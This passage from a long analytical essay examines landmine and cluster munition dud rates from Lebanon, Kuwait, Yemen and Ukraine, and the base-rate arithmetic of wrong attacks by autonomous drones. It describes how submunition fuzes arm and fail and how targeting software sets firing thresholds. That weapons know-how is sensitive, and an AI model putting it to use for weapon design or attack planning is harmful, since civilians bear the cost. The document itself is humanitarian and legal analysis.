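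Bosnia and Herzegovina shows the opposite pattern. At the end of 2024 it still reported about 823 square kilometres of land containing or suspected of containing anti-personnel mines, one of the largest areas in the world, but it had fewer than ten casualties in the preliminary data for 2025. Neighbouring Croatia, which has declared itself mine-free after nearly 30 years of clearance, also had fewer than ten. Bosnians have had three decades to learn where the mines are, unlike Syrians returning to a village they left ten years ago.

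*Teknisk Ukeblad* reports that 22 countries in the mine treaty cleared about 388 square kilometres in 2025, 18% less than in 2024. But the area is only a loose guide to the danger removed. Of the roughly 1,115 square kilometres that treaty members released for use in 2024, 80% needed no digging, because surveyors who questioned residents and checked records concluded the land was safe.

### Missing soldiers and uncounted weapons

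The civilian share of casualties depends heavily on which soldiers are counted. All 314 cluster munition casualties recorded for 2024 were civilians, but only because the researchers judged the military reports too unreliable to use. ACLED's notes contain unconfirmed estimates of about 180 soldiers killed. Adding them would lower the civilian share to about 64%, even without counting wounded soldiers. The recorded share fell to 87% in 2025, but this is no evidence that the munitions became better at hitting soldiers.

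The mine figures have the same weakness. In June the Monitor put the civilian share for 2025 at 95%. Five months later, with about 1,900 more casualties in the count, it put the share at 84%. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, yet the Monitor recorded 293 casualties there in 2024, fewer than half as many as in Afghanistan. That figure probably leaves out most of the soldiers hurt in Ukraine's minefields.

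Mines are meant to stop soldiers, so the absence of soldiers from the casualty records matters for judging proportionality as well as for the percentages. The Monitor records civilian harm incompletely, and it doesn't record the attacks a minefield prevented or the ground it helped to hold. Its figures alone can't establish that a particular minefield was disproportionate.

The reports also count victims but not the mines that armies have laid. An army that laid ten times as many mines as another would look ten times worse there, even if each mine were equally dangerous. Readers therefore can't calculate harm per weapon or per military task from the reports.

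### Comparing the record with drones

The Monitor's reports cover only one side of the comparison between mines and autonomous weapons that operate briefly. They leave out airstrikes, so they don't count a civilian killed in a loitering munition's attack, but they do count someone killed or injured a week later by picking up its unexploded warhead. Comparing the 6,929 casualties of 2025 with a count of drone victims would therefore reveal little about which weapon is more dangerous. Armies have also used the two in different numbers, and mines have accumulated for decades.

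Casualty records provide a rough check on the invented minefield, in which 42% of the permanent mines eventually hit a civilian. Laos is one of the few places where the number of weapons is known. It has one recorded casualty for every 33,000 submunitions dropped, and Vietnam has one for every 45,000. Most of the submunitions exploded on landing, so the casualty rate per dud is higher. But even if only ten million explosive remnants had ever lain in Laos, there would be fewer than one recorded casualty per thousand remnants. If true casualties were ten times the recorded number, the rate would still be below 1%.

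If 1% replaces 42% in the earlier calculation, the 1,000 mines would hit 10 civilians instead of 422. The 720 drone flights would then do as much harm as the mines at a false engagement rate of 0.7% instead of 29%. At a rate of 1%, the flights would have 14.4 expected victims, making them more dangerous than even mines that last 20 years.

Whether this reverses the ranking depends on why the figure is so low. If few people come near the mines, the same low encounter rate would cut the drone flights' expected victims to about 0.2, far fewer than the mines' 10. But if people live and farm there, and either the devices seldom explode when disturbed or residents have learned to avoid them, the drones would still meet just as many civilians. The Monitor counts casualties, not encounters, so its figures don't show which explanation is right. People do farm contaminated land in Laos, which suggests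 the second explanation is at least partly right.

The casualty rate is even lower in the Falklands, where the fenced minefields have caused no civilian casualties. Neither Laos nor the Falklands is a good guide to the risk from a pressure mine in a populated farming area. A person can step near or even on a dud submunition without setting it off, while a working pressure mine explodes under almost any adult. The risk from such a mine should be well above the Laotian figure, but nothing in the record supports a number as high as 42%.

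## Why weapons meant to be brief stay dangerous

In the invented example, a field of 1,000 mines with timers hit about four civilians, while a permanent field hit 422. The lower figure depended on all but one of the mines becoming inert within 120 days, and real mines may be less reliable. If 25 of them stayed live as long as permanent mines do, the field would hit about 14 civilians, as many as the 720 drone flights at a false engagement rate of 1%. A failure rate of 2.5% is therefore enough to change which weapon does more harm.

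Armies and manufacturers claim failure rates below 1% for their best munitions. Deminers and auditors have repeatedly found more duds than those claims allow.

### How a submunition explodes, and why some don't

*A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), published by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, describes the usual artillery submunition as a small steel cylinder that pierces armour and throws out fragments. A timer opens the shell several hundred metres up, and a charge pushes the submunitions out. Each one trails a loop of ribbon, which catches the air, steadies the fall and unscrews a pin called the striker. This frees a slide that carries the detonator into line beneath the striker, arming the submunition. When it hits something hard, the striker jabs the detonator and sets off the main charge.

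A failure at any of these steps leaves a dud. *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that in about half of the duds testers examined from American rockets, the arming screw had not loosened fully. About a fifth had struck the ground at the wrong angle. The screw had a basic design flaw, since it loosened clockwise while the rocket's spin turned the submunition the other way and could tighten it. The Army reversed the screw's direction, but so late in production that fewer than 1% of the rockets had the improved version.

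Other failures come from the place and the people. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, a study of an Israeli submunition, describe several:

- **Soft ground and plants.** Mud, snow or thick vegetation cushions the impact. Ribbons also catch in trees, leaving armed submunitions hanging above the ground.
- **Release height.** If the shell opens too low, the submunitions have no time to arm. On a steep slope, a small error in range can make a large difference to the height.
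- **Age.** Parts corrode, and the slow-burning compounds in some fuzes decay faster than the rest.
- **Handling.** Tired gun crews under fire set fuzes wrongly or damage shells.

A larger shell would simply plough through leaves or soft soil, but a submunition weighing 300 grams may not hit hard enough to explode.

A dud has often stopped partway through arming, and a later knock can complete the process. King and colleagues report tests in which forces similar to those of rough handling armed and then detonated submunitions that had landed unarmed. Some submunitions also carry a second fuze, a loose ball meant to fire the charge at any angle of impact. The GICHD warns that if this fuze doesn't fire on landing, it can act as an anti-handling device when someone moves the dud.

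### Three ways to end the danger

The invented minefield combined a self-destruct timer with self-deactivation when the battery runs out. A third method, self-neutralisation, uses a built-in mechanism to make the munition inoperable, for example by locking the parts of the fuze out of alignment.

A munition that self-destructs leaves nothing for a farmer to find, but it explodes wherever it lies. Self-neutralization and self-deactivation leave the explosive in the ground, and a passer-by cannot tell an inert mine from a live one, so the land may stay unused until deminers clear it. Unlike the other two methods, self-deactivation does not depend on a working mechanism, because the battery will run down even if the timer is broken.

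A backup helps only if it can work when the main fuze fails. In the M85, the movement that arms the submunition also lights a 15-second fuse, which should detonate the charge if the impact does not. If the submunition never arms, the fuse never works. The two systems also share one detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both.

### The M85 in Lebanon

When governments were negotiating the cluster munition treaty in 2007, many regarded the M85 as the best submunition available. Some wanted the treaty to allow submunitions that had self-destruct mechanisms or failed less than 1% of the time. King and colleagues examined how reliably M85s had worked in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired them in 2006. Norwegian People's Aid published the study, and the Norwegian government, which was leading the treaty talks, paid for it.

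The researchers started with 107 places where deminers had reported M85s or a nearly identical submunition that lacks the self-destruct device. They confirmed M85s at 19 of them and studied six in detail. At each site they worked out how many shells had opened properly, multiplied that by the 49 submunitions in each shell, and compared the total with the number of duds. This gave firm results at three sites.

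| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Aytarun, east | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Near Aytarun, south-east | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The combined count was 42 duds among 392 submunitions, or about 11%. It excluded shells that had opened too low or not at all. Including them at Bafliyah would have raised the rate there to 25%. Duds were still killing people months later. In April 2007, a buried M85 killed a woman in the village of Aynata when she disturbed it while working in her garden.

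The study acknowledges a bias in its sample. Deminers reported only places where they had found duds, so strikes that left none were missing. This bias alone is too small to explain the result. If each submunition had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the others would leave 1.3 on average. The eight shells at the three sites left more than five each.

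But failures might not be independent, because all the submunitions in a shell share the same spin and handling. A few bad shells could leave many duds while most left none. For the true rate to be 1%, these eight shells would need to be the only bad ones among about 86. The study can't exclude that, but evidence from elsewhere makes it unlikely. A Norwegian explosives specialist in Iraq recalled finding two to four M85 duds per British shell in 2003, which would be a failure rate of 4% to 8%. The British army had assumed 0.74%. The study's lowest field estimate, 1.5% to 3%, came from a partial search in Lebanon, and the deminers who made it expected a full search to find more duds.

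A 2006 test by the Norwegian army came much closer to the claim. The army fired 9,408 M85s onto hard gravel, and 104 failed, or 1.11%. Hard ground suits the impact fuze, so only 35 submunitions armed and then failed to explode on impact. The self-destruct device destroyed 26 of them. Another 95 never armed, so the device could not work on them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38%.

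In Lebanon the self-destruct device probably did much more. About half the duds there had armed fully, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had failed. If the device worked three times out of four, as in Norway, it destroyed about three other submunitions for every armed dud, and without it roughly a quarter of the M85s would have become duds. The UN-backed mine action centre in southern Lebanon considered 25% a realistic rate for all the submunitions fired there, most of them older American types without self-destruction. This calculation assumes that the device was as reliable in Lebanon as on the range, but it suggests that self-destruction can more than halve the number of duds and still leave ten times the claimed maximum.

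Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study in September 2025, after Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) argues that no submunition on the market or in development would significantly change the study's conclusions, and it rejects the claim that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat.

### Ten shells for Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States announced it would send Ukraine artillery shells filled with submunitions. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, said their dud rate was below 2.35%, compared with 30% to 40% for Russian ones. According to The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report*, he based the figure on five tests between 1998 and 2020 and declined to release them because they were classified. The shells were M864s and M483A1s, and an American official said the tests used live firing, according to European Pravda's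 *US explains why its cluster munitions pose less of a threat* (2023), which cited CNN. Cluster Munition Monitor (2023) noted that the US had not explained how it arrived at the figure.

Older American figures for these submunitions differ widely. When the Army accepted new batches of M483A1 shells, it test-fired samples in mild weather, and GAO found that 2% to 2.8% of the submunitions failed. The 2.35% figure is close to the middle of that range. But an Army study of July 2000, cited in GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), put the failure rate for the same submunitions at over 14%. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances* repeats a New York Times report of 14% or more under real conditions.

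Each M483A1 shell holds 88 submunitions, so ten shells release 880. About 21 of these would be duds at a dud rate of 2.35%, and about 123 at 14%. Each M864 shell holds 72, so ten would leave about 17 or 101 duds at the same rates.

Both rates may be accurate for the shells that produced them, because batches vary. In 1990, testers found two batches of artillery submunitions in which more than 40% failed. Kahl said the US would send only shells with rates below 2.35%. The tests are classified, so nobody outside the Pentagon can check which batches it tested or whether any of the shells landed on soft ground, as many do in Ukraine.

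A high dud rate affects the army that fires the shells less than it affects the people who later live where they land. Ten M483A1 shells produce about 859 explosions at the lower rate and 757 at the higher one. That is 12% fewer explosions, but almost six times as many duds. According to GAO, one testing document recommended making up for a poor batch by firing more. To get 100 explosions, an army has to fire about 105 submunitions if 5% fail, leaving five duds, and 167 if 40% fail, leaving 67.

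The Army also had little reason to worry that duds would harm its own soldiers, because it had developed its submunition rockets to stop a Soviet advance in Europe and did not expect to move through the areas it had shelled. Half the batches of rockets made from 1984 to 1989 had more duds than the 5% goal allowed, and the Army did not investigate until December 1989. In the 1991 Gulf War, American troops advanced over their own duds, and American submunitions killed at least 25 of them.

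### Self-destructing mines in the Gulf War

GAO's 2002 report also covers the largest combat use of American self-destructing mines. US forces used about 118,000 of them in 1991, nearly all dropped by aircraft. Their timers were set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if a timer failed, the battery should have run out within 120 days. The Pentagon rated the timer 99.99% reliable and the battery shutdown more than 99.999% reliable. It said tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years had left none live.

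At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 12 mines should have outlasted their timers. Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait, reported finding 1,977. That alone is 1.7% of all the mines used, and the total for the other sectors and Iraq is unknown.

The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had misidentified some ordnance. Its best example was an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, of which the contractor reported 746 although American forces had fired only 432. GAO replied that the department had offered no alternative count and had used the contractor's data in its own study. The department's manager for mines had visited the clearance work and judged the contractor's record-keeping thorough and accurate. Even without the disputed type, the contractor's count is 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the expected number.

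The count of 1,977 mines does not show how many could still have exploded when stepped on. They had failed to self-destruct, but their batteries may have died on schedule. Some may never have armed, and a mine that does not receive its launch signals does not start its timer. In tests of the air-dropped type, 3% to 5% of the mines that survived landing did not arm. In a test of another American system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but testers classed only one of them as a dud that could explode.

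According to the Army's own field manual, 2% to 5% of these mines fail to self-destruct as intended, far more than 0.01%, and soldiers must treat any survivors as unexploded ordnance. Former employees of the contractor also said that mines they took to be American had exploded on their own more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. A dead battery can stop a fuze from firing, but the explosive stays sensitive.

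In the hypothetical minefield, the battery matters more than the timer. If 5% of the 1,000 mines outlast their timers but almost all of those then lose power, the field still does less harm than drones with a 1% error rate. If 2.5% stay able to fire, it no longer does less harm. The Kuwaiti evidence is strong evidence against the claim made for the timers but provides little information about the batteries. The M85's failure rate does not settle the question, because its mechanical fuze has no battery to run down.

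### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The CBU-105 is an American bomb meant to avoid both selection errors and lasting danger. It releases ten canisters on parachutes, and each throws out four submunitions called skeets, which use infrared and other sensors to find vehicles. A skeet that finds no target is meant to destroy itself, and has a self-deactivation feature as a backup. The US government said fewer than 1% would be left unexploded.

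Human Rights Watch investigated at least five attacks in Yemen in 2015 in which a Saudi-led coalition used the bomb. Photographs from two of them, at al-Amar on 27 April and at a fort in Sanhan on 21 May, each show a canister with all four skeets still attached. A guard at Sanhan said he saw at least 20 unexploded skeets there a week after the attack.

Two sites show that the weapon can fail in combat, and that all four skeets in a canister can fail together. They do not establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many canisters worked. A witness at al-Amar saw about 40 parachutes, and a photographer found 11 canisters at Sanhan, which must have come from at least two bombs. If about 60 canisters fell in the two attacks, two complete failures would be a rate of about 3%. But even if only 1% of canisters fail, the chance of two or more failures among 60 is about one in eight. Investigators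 are also more likely to find and photograph failures, since a skeet that works leaves only fragments.

The guard's count is harder to reconcile with the claim. Two bombs carry 80 skeets, so 20 duds would be a quarter of them. More bombs may have fallen, but it would take 50 to bring the rate down to 1%. However, his count is one witness's estimate, and the photographs confirm only part of it.

Proving a failure rate below 1% would also be expensive. Testers would need about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it. If the skeets in a canister fail together, each canister counts as one trial, so the test would take 300 canisters, or 30 bombs. Human Rights Watch puts the price at about $360,000 per bomb, so the bombs alone would cost about $11 million, and a single failure would mean testing more.

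Skeets that did explode also hurt people. On 12 December 2015, wind carried some of the parachutes from an attack on a military port towards the fishing village of al-Hayma, 1.5 kilometres away. Explosions there injured two children and a woman, who lost her lower leg. The evidence does not show whether the skeets misidentified something as a vehicle or self-destructed.

### The American 1% rule

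According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), the Pentagon decided in June 2008 that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, with no exceptions. It reversed the decision in November 2017. Commanders may now use older munitions in extreme situations, and the Pentagon will keep them until it has enough replacements, with no deadline. New munitions must either meet the 1% standard or have "advanced features to minimize the risks" from duds. A submunition with a self-destruct device could therefore qualify without meeting the standard, even though the M85, which had such a device, failed about 10% of the time.

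Since the end of 2009, Congress has set its own limit on exports, allowing transfers only if no more than 1% of the submunitions remain unexploded "after arming", across the environments in which armies are meant to use them. A skeet stuck in its canister has probably never armed, so it may not count towards the 1%, and neither would most of the M85s that failed in the Norwegian test. The shells for Ukraine exceeded the limit even at a dud rate of 2.35%, but the Biden administration sent them under a provision that lets a president set such restrictions aside.

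The Pentagon is buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 it signed a $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new artillery shell called the XM1208 (The Intercept, *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons*, 2026). HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, lists the contract's ceiling as $829 million. The shell releases nine submunitions that explode in the air, and its designers aimed for a dud rate below 1%. The Army says the shell has passed all required tests, but there are no public data on how it performs in combat.

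In *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026), Human Rights Watch condemned both the purchase and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's December 2025 decision to loosen limits on anti-personnel mines. Humanity & Inclusion told The Intercept that the shell would be inhumane even at a 1% dud rate, because it would still leave many duds. The number of duds depends more on the number of submunitions than on the dud rate.

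| Ten shells of this type | Submunitions | Duds at 1% | Duds at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| M483A1 | 880 | 9 | 123 |
| M864 | 720 | 7 | 101 |
| M85 type | 490 | 5 | 69 |
| XM1208 | 90 | 1 | 13 |

If the XM1208 failed as often as the older submunitions did in the Army's 2000 study, ten shells would leave 13 duds, fewer than ten M483A1 shells would leave at the failure rate the US claimed for Ukraine. The Army would lose this advantage if it had to fire about ten times as many of the new shells to get the same effect. Because the new submunitions explode in the air, soft ground should also be less of a problem, although any that fail still fall to the ground.

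### Drones that come down unexploded

An armed drone usually carries a single warhead, which limits how many duds it can leave. Norwegian People's Aid calculates that, at a 10% failure rate, 500 missiles with one warhead each would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles with 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500.

A drone that searches for targets often finds none. On the invented mountain road, 720 flights destroyed 40 vehicles and hit about four civilians, so about 676 flights ended without an attack. Each of those drones still had its warhead, and it had to return to base, destroy itself or come down somewhere. Jamming, a flat battery or a broken rotor can bring a drone down before it returns or destroys itself.

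How long the wreck stays dangerous depends on its fuze. If the flight battery powers the fuze, the fuze stops working once the battery is flat, much as a self-deactivating mine does. Some fuzes need no battery, such as a piezoelectric type described by the GICHD, in which a blow to the nose of the munition generates the electric charge that sets it off. A warhead with this fuze could explode when a child kicks it or a plough hits it, long after the drone has lost power.

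If 1% of the 676 drones leave a live warhead on the ground, there will be about seven. At the M85's field rate of 10%, there will be about 68. If 1% of those 68 eventually hit someone, a generous reading of the Laotian record, they would cause fewer than one casualty. At the 42% assumed for the permanent mines, they would cause about 28, eight times as many as the drones hit while flying. The lower casualty figure seems closer to the truth, because a drone's wreck is easier to see than a buried mine and has no pressure plate. An army can also record where it lost contact with each drone and give deminers a list of places to search, which it cannot do for 880 submunitions scattered by ten shells.

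## How machine target selection fails, and what longer operation does to it

The earlier calculations assumed a fixed false engagement rate, usually 1%, for the drones' software. In the field, that rate depends on the sensors, the target profile and the threshold for firing, and it can rise while the weapon is active. Even a steady 1% can produce many wrong attacks in an area with few military objects.

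### From sensor to strike

Target selection starts with sensor data, which may be radio signals, engine noise, ground vibration, heat, radar reflections or camera images, depending on the weapon's design. Every sensor misses something. For example, the Harpy's sensor can detect a radar without detecting that it stands on a school.

The software then compares the signal with the target profile. A ship's defensive gun may check only whether an object has the speed and heading of an incoming missile. Newer weapons use a model trained on labelled images to score how closely each object resembles a target such as a tank. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) gives examples of how matching goes wrong. Anti-tank weapons that detect engine noise or ground vibration may mistake heavy farm or construction machinery for armoured vehicles. A hypothetical drone that looks for armed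 people may mistake a cleaner's broom for a rifle and shoot the cleaner.

Finally, the weapon fires if the score passes a threshold and the object is within any area and time limits people have set. With a lower threshold, the weapon fires at more tanks, but also at more tractors it mistakes for tanks.

Before any of this, people choose the profile. If it also fits civilian objects, software that works perfectly will attack them.

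### Why rare targets mean many wrong attacks

Suppose a weapon sees 1,000 objects on the roads of a district, and 20 of them are military. It attacks 95% of the military objects and wrongly attacks 1% of the others. That makes 19 correct attacks and about 10 wrong ones, so roughly a third of its attacks are wrong.

The share of its attacks that are wrong depends on how many of the objects are military, as well as on the 1%.

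| Military objects among 1,000 | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 84% |

A test can hide this. If a manufacturer tests the software on 500 tanks and 500 tractors, the software will attack 475 tanks and five tractors, and the manufacturer can truthfully report that 99% of the attacks were correct. A third of the same software's attacks on the roads of the district are wrong.

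The number of wrong attacks hardly changes between the rows, but the military gain falls from 190 objects to two. An army that sends the weapon to an area the enemy has mostly left therefore does about as much harm for almost no advantage, which matters for proportionality.

To cut the share of wrong attacks to 5% with 20 military objects, engineers would have to reduce the false engagement rate tenfold, to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold would help, but the weapon would then miss more real targets. Sending the weapon where few other objects resemble its targets is often easier. Wood points out that warships have no civilian counterparts that a weapon could reasonably confuse them with, and that anti-missile systems fire at objects that can only be hostile.

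The same arithmetic applies to human operators. A pilot who mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank will also make many wrong attacks where tanks are rare. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and that stress and bias make real soldiers much worse. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than people do. But a pilot who hears that the tanks left yesterday can become more doubtful that the next tank-like shape is a tank, while software with a fixed threshold will treat it as before.

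### What changes while the weapon is active

A commander who launches a weapon relies on an assessment of the area at launch, and that assessment becomes outdated. Suppose drones patrol the district for a week and detect 980 civilian objects every day, while the enemy withdraws and the number of military objects halves each day.

| Day | Military objects | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
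|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 51% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 97% |

The software is as good on the seventh day as on the first. Over the week the drones make about 38 correct attacks and 69 wrong ones. An army that grounded them after the first day would make half the correct attacks but only a seventh of the wrong ones.

Longer operation also brings the weapon into contact with more civilians. In the example the daily number stays constant, so a week means seven times as many encounters as a day. In a real district the number may rise once the fighting moves on and residents return to check their houses, much as mine casualties rose in Syria when people went home.

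Conditions also become different from those in which engineers tested the software. Snow changes the look of a road, and armies change their vehicles. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults. An army that widens its target profile to include them will hit more ordinary cars. If the false engagement rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over the week, the drones make about 137 wrong attacks instead of 69.

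In the earlier formula, doubling the active time doubled the harm. If the encounter rate and the false engagement rate also rise with time, doubling the time more than doubles the harm.

Longer operation can also improve selection if the weapon uses the time to watch before it fires. Wood suggests that in civil wars, where fighters often wear no uniform, the weapon should treat everyone as a civilian until it recognises someone using a weapon against soldiers or protected people. It would have to observe people for a while, and it would miss lookouts and porters, whose part in the fighting is hard to see. A munition with plenty of fuel left also has less reason to adopt the "go for broke" tactic that Kish and colleagues found optimal near the end of a flight.

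How often someone reconsiders matters more. On the mountain road, the army launched 720 one-hour flights and could check before each one whether the enemy was still there. A single drone flying for 30 days would be active for the same total time, but if it had no radio link, the army would check only once, before launch.

### Lawful targets who may no longer be attacked

A soldier who surrenders still wears the uniform that fits the weapon's target profile. The law protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, including soldiers in enemy hands, soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and soldiers too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Testers who label images by uniform would score an attack on such a soldier as correct, so the false engagement rate would not include this kind of error.

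Critics such as Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow have argued that machines cannot reliably recognise surrender. Wood answers that the law does not require soldiers to infer a person's intentions, because people who want to surrender have to show it, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands. Software can learn such signs, and he cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns could already recognise several of these signs.

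Wounds are harder to judge, since a badly wounded soldier may still be fighting. Wood argues that the standard depends on the information an attacker can reasonably have. Infantry clearing a trench can see who is incapacitated, while a pilot firing at the trench from a fast aircraft cannot. The law does not hold both to the same standard.

This seems right about pilots, but it could reward armies for buying weapons with poor sensors, since users could be expected to know less when their weapons detect less. Wood partly answers this problem by saying that a weapon's limitations restrict where an army may use it and do not excuse bad results. He adds that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful. He concludes that nearly every autonomous weapon needs at least minimal means of recognising the incapacitated, unless it strikes only once and so cannot kill the people it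 has just wounded.

Limiting a weapon to a single strike solves only part of the problem. A soldier who was fighting when the commander launched the drone may have surrendered by the time it reaches him, and this is more likely after six hours than after six seconds. A mine gives him no protection, because a pressure plate cannot detect that he has surrendered.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

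Ukraine is the best place to look for evidence on how machine selection performs, but most drones there still have human operators. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single hit by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Automatic target recognition is routine, but the report says that nobody has fielded a drone able to plan, navigate, find and strike entirely by itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Elsewhere it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so even specialists use "fully autonomous" inconsistently.

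Software usually takes over in the last part of the flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator has already chosen. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes a more autonomous drone, the Bumblebee, made by a company of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which can recognise a target, lock on and fly to it with or without a pilot. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) reports that Russian drones and missiles can keep homing in on a target after they lose their link to the operator. In such cases a person has chosen the target but can no longer cancel the attack.

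A person's approval of a target may also mean less than it seems to. The Ukrainian report *«Знайшов – уразив»* by Мартищенко quotes someone praising the software for detecting a target a kilometre away that the user may not see at all. An operator who approves such a target is relying on the software's judgement.

Evidence from the older loitering munitions is similarly uncertain. Russia's Lancet can circle an area and attack without an operator's intervention, but Heller notes that a person normally supervises it and that it is unclear whether anyone has used it fully autonomously.

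On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men, near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia. Kateryna Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS report, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone using an autonomous system to kill civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Operators sent the drone to the filling station, and it picked its own target near the end of its flight. Its engineers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

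The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. They say the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, about six flew together without transmitting radio signals, and each carried a small Nvidia computer. The computer from the drone that struck was unencrypted, and its code listed the kinds of object the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed that reporters' photographs showed its product. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article includes wreckage from two other drones but none from the one that killed the three people.

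If this account is right, the deaths were not a false engagement of the kind covered by the 1% in the calculations. The software may have recognised propane tanks correctly before the drone flew into a building. People had chosen both the filling station and the profile. A filling station in a city is normally a civilian object, although it can become a military objective if it supplies an army. Better image recognition would have brought the drone closer to the propane tanks, which could have been worse for anyone nearby. Heller argues more generally that such a weapon carries out targeting rules that people have given it.

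Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were trying them in Crimea. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine* that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck with autonomous drones in a test two years earlier.

No source gives the number of autonomous attacks or how often they hit the wrong target, so nobody outside the armies can calculate a false engagement rate. The UN has much better figures for civilians hit by short-range drones, but they don't measure false engagements. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) gives 395 killed and 2,635 injured between February 2022 and April 2025, or about 80 casualties a month. In May 2026 alone, short-range drones killed 64 civilians and injured 539, according to UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed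 Conflict — May 2026* (2026). July set a new record, and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that short-range drones caused nearly one in four civilian casualties that month. In October they killed 68 people and injured 380, which UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) puts at 19% of the total.

Most of these drones had operators who could see their target through a camera. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN mission, said that many people displaced from the front describe feeling "hunted" while shopping, cycling or walking a dog. Some pilots may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, and others may have attacked them knowingly. The counts do not separate the two. In either case, choosing targets one at a time does not by itself protect civilians, because a weapon's ability to distinguish them helps only if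 the people using it want to spare them.

The casualty counts don't include the number of flights, so they don't measure autonomy or accuracy. CSIS says Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If Russia flew 200,000 in October, that month's 448 casualties would be about one for every 450 flights. This rate is in the same range as the 1 in 200 assumed for the mountain road, but it probably understates the danger where people live, since many drones fly over ground that civilians have abandoned.

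During a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, according to the October report, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region but continued to record casualties from mines. The harm from drones stopped when people stopped launching them. This evidence covers one region over a short period, and the mission gives no number for the mine casualties.

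### Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and other critics argue that autonomous weapons could not reliably tell lawful from unlawful targets, so their use would violate the rule of distinction. Wood replies that the rule governs attacks, not weapons. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either, and the law requires the user to do so. An autonomous weapon that may mistake a bulldozer for a tank is lawful in a desert but may be unlawful on a building site. Commanders therefore need to know a weapon's weaknesses and avoid using it where they would matter.

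Wood tests this with an imagined attack on an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work among the soldiers. He supposes that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside and slightly endanger an office building next door. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. He concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm normally requires the commander to use the drone.

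The obvious reply is that the bomb kills civilians because they are near the target, while the drone aims at them. Wood accepts that the drone targets civilians by mistake but denies that this violates distinction. He argues that the drone is a machine running a process, so the only attacker is the commander, who directed it at a command centre knowing that some civilians would die, just as with the bomb. Some scholars and, on Wood's reading, the International Criminal Court would say that the bomb also violates distinction. Wood rejects that view because it would let an army protect any target by placing civilians in it.

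The reply is stronger when the drone searches a wide area. In Wood's example, every civilian who dies is inside a definite military objective. In the district with 20 military objects among 1,000, the ten wrong attacks happen wherever a civilian vehicle looks like a military one, perhaps kilometres from any enemy. The law forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and "any tank in this district" is much less specific than a building. Wood could answer that the commander is attacking the enemy's armour as a whole, and he does argue that some mistaken strikes on construction vehicles can be lawful when the armour matters enough. This argument is plausible while the armour is there, but much weaker by the seventh day, when almost all of it has gone.

 

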